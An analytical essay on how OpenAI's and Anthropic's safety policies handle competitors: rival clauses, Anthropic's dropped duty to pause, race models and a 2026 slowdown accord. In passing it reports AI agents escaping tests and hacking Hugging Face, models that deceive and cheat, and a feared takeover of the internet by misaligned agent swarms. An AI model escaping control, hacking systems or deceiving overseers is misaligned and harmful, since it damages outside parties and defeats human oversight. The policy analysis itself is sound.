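The argument does not work for accidents. If a lab's own model escapes from a test and attacks other companies' computers, a rival's bad behaviour does not make that any less harmful, so the full 0.4 points count. The break-in at Hugging Face was a danger of this kind. For hacking, the Preparedness Framework calls for protection against both malicious users and a model that misbehaves by itself, but the rival clause does not distinguish between the two. A clause limited to safeguards against misuse would keep most of what is reasonable in the argument.

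Another argument for relaxing safeguards is commercial. Strict safeguards annoy honest customers, who may leave for the careless rival and so make its model more widely used and more dangerous. In the example, keeping full safeguards lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the rival's risk grows in proportion to its use, a 20% increase in use would cancel that benefit, because 20% of the rival's 2% risk is 0.4 points. A small lab's safeguards could hardly drive that many people to the rival. OpenAI's might if they blocked a lot of ordinary work, but better-aimed safeguards would be a more natural answer than weaker ones.

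### Critics, and the case for saying it openly

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was criticizing the whole industry and did not discuss the four conditions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, objected specifically to the line about rivals. He thought it showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

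Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting to the end of a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models, not to the rival clause. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the policy.

Marcus is right that the clause makes a commitment less firm. Whether that is a loss depends on how firm the commitment was before. A company under heavy pressure from a careless competitor might well have broken an absolute promise, and outsiders might not have found out for months, if ever. When the exception is stated in advance, they know what to watch for, and OpenAI has to confirm the facts and announce the change before using the exception. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology came fairly close to this defence when she told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to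 share their thinking on risk openly.

The Charter is a good example of what the defenders fear. Its promise sounded nobler than anything in the Preparedness Framework, but it lapsed when OpenAI published a new document that did not mention it. If OpenAI had set conditions for withdrawing the promise, including a public explanation, people would at least know why it is gone.

But openness has value only if the company announces its exceptions, and Bogen doubted that voluntary commitments were very reliable. She complained that developers were releasing models well before the safety documents they had promised, or without them. In the same week as the new policy, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI can also take rivals into account under the baseline-risk provision without telling anyone. The defence would be much stronger if the duty to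 disclose covered that provision too.

### Deterrence or reassurance

A published clause may also change what rivals do. OpenAI could hope that a rival will be less likely to skip safeguards if it knows OpenAI may follow, because the rival would then no longer be the only company selling a less restricted product.

The prisoner's dilemma from the start of this account gives a rough idea of how credible the threat has to be, with "testing" standing for all safety work. A rival gets 8 if both labs test, 10 if it alone skips testing and 5 if both skip. If q is the chance that OpenAI follows, skipping brings the rival

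10(1 − q) + 5q = 10 − 5q,

which is less than 8 when q is above 40%. But OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, so it would follow only part of the way. If that leaves the rival with 7 instead of 5, the chance has to exceed two thirds. OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust, after a confirmation that might take months and a public announcement that would embarrass it. A rival would be sensible to put q well below two thirds.

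The clause may instead reassure a careless rival. A company that skips safeguards risks being the only one to do so and drawing scrutiny from customers, reporters and regulators. If the market leader has already said when it would lower its own standards, that company can expect not to be alone.

Careful rivals also read the clause. In the assurance game, where each lab prefers to test if the other does, testing is worthwhile for a lab only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to test. If reading the clause lowers a lab's confidence that OpenAI will test from 80% to 70%, the lab should drop its own plan to test, even though OpenAI hasn't done anything yet. The clause might have the reverse effect on a lab that had always assumed OpenAI would give way under pressure, since the lab now knows that OpenAI won't lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level and will have to say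 so if it lowers them. Anthropic's safety policy also has clauses about rivals, so other labs may revise their expectations of Anthropic in the same way.

There is no known case of a competitor tightening or loosening its safeguards because of OpenAI's clause. The clause probably has little effect on careless companies either way, because they care more about winning customers than about another company's policy. The larger risk is that it weakens the confidence of careful companies.

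The four conditions limit the damage if OpenAI ever uses the clause, but they also make it a weak threat. The first condition requires OpenAI to establish that a rival has released a dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI could get some deterrence by publishing that finding, without lowering its own safeguards.

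## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from pausing alone to promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI adopted one. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, almost regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with three new ones that depend on competitors. All nine versions of the policy are dated, so they give an unusually clear record of how Anthropic's expectations about its rivals changed.

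### Early exceptions for reckless rivals

The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

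In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself one exception based on what other developers did. It might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would be useful in stopping that actor. Anthropic promised to consult governments first and to make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor safety practices would not have met these conditions, so Anthropic was in effect promising to stop even if OpenAI and Google carried on.

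Version 2.0, published in October 2024, set a much lower bar for relaxing safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that lowering them would then add little to the danger. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own models, and to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

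Few readers would have learned of this exception from the opening page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still summed up the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's rival clause of April 2025 came six months after Anthropic's footnote and follows the same reasoning. It is stricter in one respect, because OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the careless rival. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic.

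| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold unprotected |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 standard for protection against theft by insiders |
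| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds promises that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's oversight trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Makes the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet |

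Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December 2026.

Some of the small changes came at convenient times for Anthropic. It narrowed the insider standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also shows how easily a company can adjust a voluntary standard just before having to meet it.

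### Why Anthropic gave up the duty to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the argument for the change. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. But society cares about the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research.

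Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The same sentence was still in version 3.4 in July. Anthropic therefore gave up its duty to pause because of rival behavior it expected but had not yet seen. The footnote in version 2.0 already covered a careless rival, so the company could have kept the duty and waited to see whether one appeared.

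Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons in the announcement of version 3.0. It had struggled to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, politicians had become less interested in regulation, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security strong enough to stop the most capable spy agencies "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it felt that this would defeat their purpose.

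Anthropic divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The lists differ most on AI that can automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. It also calls for evidence that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own list consists of tasks, such as ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a company can complete all of them without being able to show that its model is safe.

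The company's list does set a minimum for existing dangers. Anthropic promised to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. It also promised to publish a Roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, Risk Reports that assess the danger from all its models.

The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and has met at least one goal early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It finished in October 2026. A goal can evidently push a company to work without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose this goal and graded the result itself.

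### Three promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what the company will do in three situations, the same three it introduced in February.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes its lead is significant |
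| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it matches them |
| **General upleveling.** It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

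A model counts as "highly capable" here only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was dangerous solely because it helped people make weapons would not trigger either duty to delay, though Anthropic would still have its own list of safeguards to follow.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and a third lab are all about to finish highly capable models. OpenAI can make a strong argument that its model is safe, but Anthropic and the third lab can't. Anthropic has no duty to wait as a leader would, because it isn't in the lead. It also has no duty to match OpenAI's safety before going ahead, because that promise applies only when all close competitors are careful. If OpenAI has a better safeguard that is easy to copy, Anthropic has to try to copy it, but may release its model in the meantime. A close race with one careless rival therefore creates no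 duty to delay, although people most fear that companies will cut corners in this kind of race.

The same is true if the third lab is careful but Anthropic lacks strong evidence of it. The duties in each case show that this is a bigger change from the earlier versions than the treatment of careless rivals.

| If Anthropic's safeguards have fallen behind and... | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
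|---|---|---|---|
| it is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| all close rivals are demonstrably careful | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| the race is close and one rival is dangerously careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| the race is close and nobody knows how careful the rivals are | Pause | Pause | No duty to delay |

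Version 2 of the policy required Anthropic to stop unless it could identify a dangerous rival. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to stop only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When the evidence is poor, the policy therefore now favours going ahead, whereas it used to favour waiting. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and promises to use its best judgement.

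The promise applies only if all competitors are careful, so it also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic has four close rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If Anthropic can get strong evidence about a careful rival only half the time, the chance that a given rival is careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of it falls to 40%, and the chance for all four is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%.

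This weakens the promise as an incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab that commits to copying its rival gives the rival a reason to test. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could have that effect if it had only one rival. With four, one rival's care can oblige Anthropic to wait only if the other three are also careful, and the probability of that is 51% even with perfect information. A rival considering slowing down could not count on Anthropic to follow.

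The promise for when Anthropic is ahead has a different weakness, since it lasts only as long as the lead. If the company stops completely with a three-month lead, it has three months to make its safety argument, and then the promise ends whether or not it has succeeded. That time is useful, and a company determined to race would not promise it. But Anthropic had no clear lead over OpenAI on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, so on that evidence the promise would have had no effect.

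### What rivals would need to know about each other

Conditional promises work only if companies can see how careful their competitors are, and competition gives companies reasons to hide this. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

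This may well have been the right decision, because publishing research methods could intensify a race. But it also makes it hard for a competitor with its own version of Appendix A to gather strong evidence about Anthropic. If every developer protects its secrets this way, none can easily establish that the others are careful, and the duty to match them never takes effect. An outside assessor can partly solve this problem by reviewing the private evidence and publishing only a conclusion. METR did this, and agreed with Anthropic that the models it reviewed posed a low risk of catastrophe.

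Anthropic also set rules for itself in case it goes ahead because others are dangerous anyway. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a Risk Report that relies on this marginal-risk argument while the industry's overall risk is high must:

- compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
- describe the benefits, if any, of carrying on
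- list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. These rules are better than the baseline-risk provision in OpenAI's policy, which requires no announcement.

### Did rivals follow?

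When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the policy, it reviewed what it had hoped the original would achieve. A company's assessment of its own predictions deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic admitted several failures, and outsiders can check much of what it wrote. The review includes the best public test of the race to the top.

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it wrote that if other leading developers adopted the same standard, they might start to compete on solving safety problems. It gave no probability or date, so this was closer to a hope than to a forecast that anyone could score.

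Rivals did adopt similar policies, OpenAI after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Anthropic wrote that both had done so "within a few months". Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against requests about biological weapons.

It is less clear that they were following Anthropic's example. METR had helped develop the idea of such policies and was promoting it across the industry. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety and asked leading companies to publish their safety practices beforehand. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies with risk thresholds by the following February. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit began, and Meta published its own just before the February deadline. Those dates suggest that governments influenced those two companies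 at least as much as Anthropic did. Imitation is more plausible for OpenAI, which adopted its policy soon after Anthropic's, though it had also announced a preparedness team before the British summit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way good practices spread. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, because a few hundred researchers are in great demand and their employers want to keep them. But he names no company or practice, so nobody can check whether the interest led to any change.

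Amodei thinks the race to the top works best if Anthropic is the leading company, and he accepts the drawback that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Judging the strategy would require weighing the danger of that extra speed against the benefit of better safety practices at other companies, and nobody has measured either.

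Rivals did write similar policies, as predicted, and Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit. There is much less evidence for the more important prediction, that these policies would lead companies to compete to keep improving their safeguards. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had clauses that could excuse weaker safeguards if other developers were careless.

### Did the policies become law?

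Amodei told the British summit in November 2023 that such policies should be a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. This part of the plan was moderately successful. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar requirements. GovAI confirms that all three built on the companies' policies.

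The laws adopted the form of the policies more than the promise to pause, and they let developers choose many of their own thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through a separate document, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The larger hope was that governments would step in once models became too dangerous for any company to safeguard adequately alone. By February 2026 Anthropic admitted that government action had been slow, that discussions of safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States, and that the growth in AI capabilities had not by itself made lawmakers more active. The company has not given up, since Anthropic (2026) lists safety as "a universal practice backstopped by law" among the measures of its own success.

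### Could anyone measure the thresholds?

A promise to pause at a threshold works only if tests can show when a model has reached it, and Anthropic was too optimistic about the tests. The 2023 policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic would have to recognise the danger in a model trained with about a sixth of the effective computing power of one that crossed the threshold. In a review a year later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its methods could not make such predictions confidently and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer.

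Biological risk was just as hard to assess. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that they were safe. But a model that answers questions well may still not help a beginner much in a laboratory, so Anthropic supported a long trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

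Anthropic responded to this uncertainty cautiously, by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. But the plan was also meant to persuade governments and competitors to act by showing them that Anthropic's models had reached a dangerous level. The company could not make that case convincingly when its own staff were unsure.

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Under the February 2026 definition, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Under the definition adopted in April, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

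Doubling the speed means making two normal years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At double speed, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to meet. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to research and the rate it would expect without AI. A further speed-up also has to seem likely, whereas in version 3.1 it only had to be possible. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress would not count even if AI tools were sustaining it. The distinction is sensible, but this was the third definition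 in less than five months.

Even with full access to the data, experts have struggled to apply the definition. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5% below the threshold of two, a gap far smaller than the measurement's uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described it as plausible that models in use on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

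### Across the threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the stock market filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration.

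Anthropic had written Appendix A for this situation. Its promise about being in the lead applies only if it expects a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic seems to have met the first part of that condition, but OpenAI's public models were about as good as its own. The duty to match competitors requires strong evidence that all of them could contain the risk, and no such evidence is public. So under the appendix, Anthropic probably had no duty to delay anything. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

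Version 2.2 would have been more demanding. It also had a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up progress, though defined differently. If that version had still been in force and its threshold had been met, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it had the required safeguards in place or could cite a dangerous rival as grounds for lowering them.

The finding should still have some effect. The policy calls for an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic has its list of planned security work. But the public can't check the forecasts behind the finding. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much it expected progress to speed up, and it withheld forecasts for future models from METR's public report.

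### The dispute over the dropped pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with TIME in February 2026. He said the company felt that stopping its own model training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that promises to act alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Whether he is right depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying in the race. Let *a* be the yearly risk of disaster from its own models and *R* the risk from its rivals if Anthropic were not at the frontier. Suppose that by staying there it prevents a fraction *f* of that risk, for example through safety research that the others adopt. The total risk is then *a* + (1 − *f*)*R* if it carries on and *R* if it pauses, so pausing is safer when

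*a* > *fR*.

If Anthropic's models add 0.5% a year to the risk and its rivals' would add 4%, Anthropic has to prevent more than an eighth of the rivals' risk to justify continuing. If its own models add 1%, it has to prevent more than a quarter. These numbers are invented, but they show that Kaplan's argument gets weaker as Anthropic's models become more dangerous, unless the company's influence grows too. If Anthropic's presence makes rivals hurry, as some critics believe, the share of their risk it prevents, *f*, could be negative, in which case pausing would always reduce the risk.

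Nobody has tested the prediction that stopping alone would help, because Anthropic is not known to have paused under the old rule. It put ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost in May 2025, so the rule did not force it to pause. Gan's model of three labs, described earlier, suggests that rivals would partly match one lab's slowdown. That is some evidence against the claim that a lone pause helps nobody, but the model doesn't cover the danger that concerns Anthropic, which is that less careful companies would take the lead.

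Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, made a different argument in a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. This could happen if staff believed that a pause would be pointless and that an honest answer about a threshold would trigger one, because they would then have a strong reason to find that the model fell just short. They might also spend months meeting the letter of a requirement when other work would reduce the risk more.

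Anthropic's announcement in November fits this argument. The company declared, based only on expectations, that it had met its most important threshold. It might well have avoided doing so if the declaration could have halted its research. A critic could reply that the declaration was easy to make because it no longer committed the company to much. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to tell investors about a risk of this size.

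Other critics worried about losing fixed points at which somebody has to act. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME that he worried about danger growing gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. The old thresholds were supposed to provide such moments. They worked so badly as measurements that they might not have done so in practice, but they still required somebody to make a decision, even if the point at which it came was uncertain.

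The angriest reactions were about trust. Some readers of Karnofsky's post objected that Anthropic's staff had told them the policy was binding. Private conversations are hard to verify, but the public record partly supports the complaint. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that such policies were the best way to get AI developers to stop when they should, so a reader could fairly have concluded that Anthropic would stop.

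Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He also pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. Both points are true, and anyone who had read the footnote in version 2.0 could have foreseen much of the change. But people relied partly on what they took to be a promise when deciding where to work and which company to support, and most of them would not have read the footnotes.

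Anthropic announced the change openly and before the old rule had forced it to stop, which was more honest than leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to honour. But the change makes the company's remaining promises less valuable to rivals. A lab in the assurance game has to trust its rival before it tests, and it can't easily trust one that has already rewritten its main commitment and can rewrite the rest with its own board's approval.

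In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a developer can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He is judging the company as a whole, but the point also applies to its policy. In his view, Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems of AI safety are hard but solvable with its methods, and much less good to those who think they are harder than that. The same disagreement explains much of the dispute about pausing. Someone who expects Anthropic's safety research to succeed will want it to stay at the frontier, while someone who expects it to fail will see little reason to accept the extra danger.

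### Free to pause

Version 3.1 came out five weeks after the rewrite. Anthropic added that its promises about competitors did not prevent it from being cautious in cases they didn't cover, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. In its changelog, the company described this as a clarification. Anthropic had always been free to pause, as any company is. With this addition, it answered readers who thought version 3.0 ruled out pausing alone, but it did not restore the duty to do so.

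Anthropic used this freedom on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Nolan describes a delay in training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company would use the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," a condition that does not mention competitors.

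The delay counts against the idea that a company under competitive pressure can't slow down alone. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. But a competitor would need much longer than six weeks to overtake a leading developer for good, and a year-long pause might get a very different reception. Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development altogether. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it appears in his essay and not in the company's policy, and he did not explain what evidence would change his mind.

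## The September 2026 call to slow down, and what rivals did next

For much of 2026, before Anthropic delayed its own model in November, its leaders suggested that developers slow down together. In January, Amodei and Hassabis spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor joined, and in June Anthropic called for a way for developers to pause together. Nobody could take up these conditional offers, because there was no agreement to join and no way to check whether others were complying.

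On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask anyone to halt training. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

### Three steps, one of them binding

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that in six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those but more capable could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This public warning was unusually specific, with a window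 of March to September 2027.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had plenty to study. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
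|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get lasting, employee-like access to a developer | Each developer; Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on how fast unchecked progress may go | Developers in democracies, with help from governments |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The United States and its allies |

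Only the first step is a unilateral commitment. It is meant to let outsiders verify any slowdown, much as some bank regulators place supervisors among a bank's own staff, but the slowdown itself would come from the second step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

He also wrote that pacing by democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies have over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious danger to national security.

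Amodei wanted a year or two of extra time for safety work, but under this limit a three-month lead allows only three extra months, however gently the leader slows down. The estimates described earlier put the lead at three to ten months, and Anthropic has described Chinese labs as "not far behind" on model intelligence. Unless the lead is much longer than those estimates, most of the time Amodei wanted would have to come from the third step, or from export controls that slow China down.

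The third step is also the hardest, and Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He reasoned that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

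### Nine hours of replies

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York on a Saturday. By evening the heads of three competitors had endorsed it in public.

| Who | When | Reply | What he committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman | 12:30 p.m. | "we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | 7 p.m. | "the direction is correct" | Nothing specific; details "need working through" |

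Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. He also promised the least, although any real agreement would require his company, by then called SpaceXAI, to change its plans.

Altman gave the only reply that an outsider could later check. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, ABC News reported. He also said the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI. None of the three specified a speed, a date or a model he would hold back.

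OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei published his essay. It had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Gibson reported that it delayed its Astra model in the week before the essay to strengthen safeguards. On the Friday, a day before the essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. So the essay probably explains the wording and timing of Altman's reply better than it explains his company's caution.

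All three men were also under pressure from outside the industry. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. So even an executive who privately disagreed with Amodei would have had good reason to tweet the same thing.

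Late that night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that favour the leading companies) or "an election-season psyop".

Sacks was right that any developer can slow down whenever it likes. But a refusal to go first would not prove bad faith, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma sincerely wants everyone to test and would still lose by testing alone. His challenge is a better test of a company's sincerity when the company would give up little by acting alone. If it calls the danger catastrophic but won't take even a small step of that kind, it is hard to believe.

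Amodei's critics were also suspicious because a leader gains if everyone slows down and keeps their places. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. His larger objection was to letting the industry police itself. The complaint about motive is plausible but hard to test, because a sincere leader and a cynical one would have published much the same essay, though the cynical one would have had less reason to invite outside assessors.

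### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, the companies signed something. On 29 September President Trump and six executives put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories listed by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

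1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that it doesn't hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others and sees that problems get fixed.

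None of the four layers limits how fast a company may build more capable models. A developer could double its speed and still comply, as long as it monitored the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which covers part of Amodei's second step, but they left out his limits on the rate of progress.

The third layer resembles a weaker version of Amodei's first step. An auditor who visits once a year and reads documents could satisfy it, whereas he had asked for people who stay on site, with badges and company laptops.

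The signatories committed to the accord's measures whether or not those measures ever become law, and nothing in its four layers lets one company relax its commitments because a rival has. In that respect, the accord is firmer than the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. But it creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

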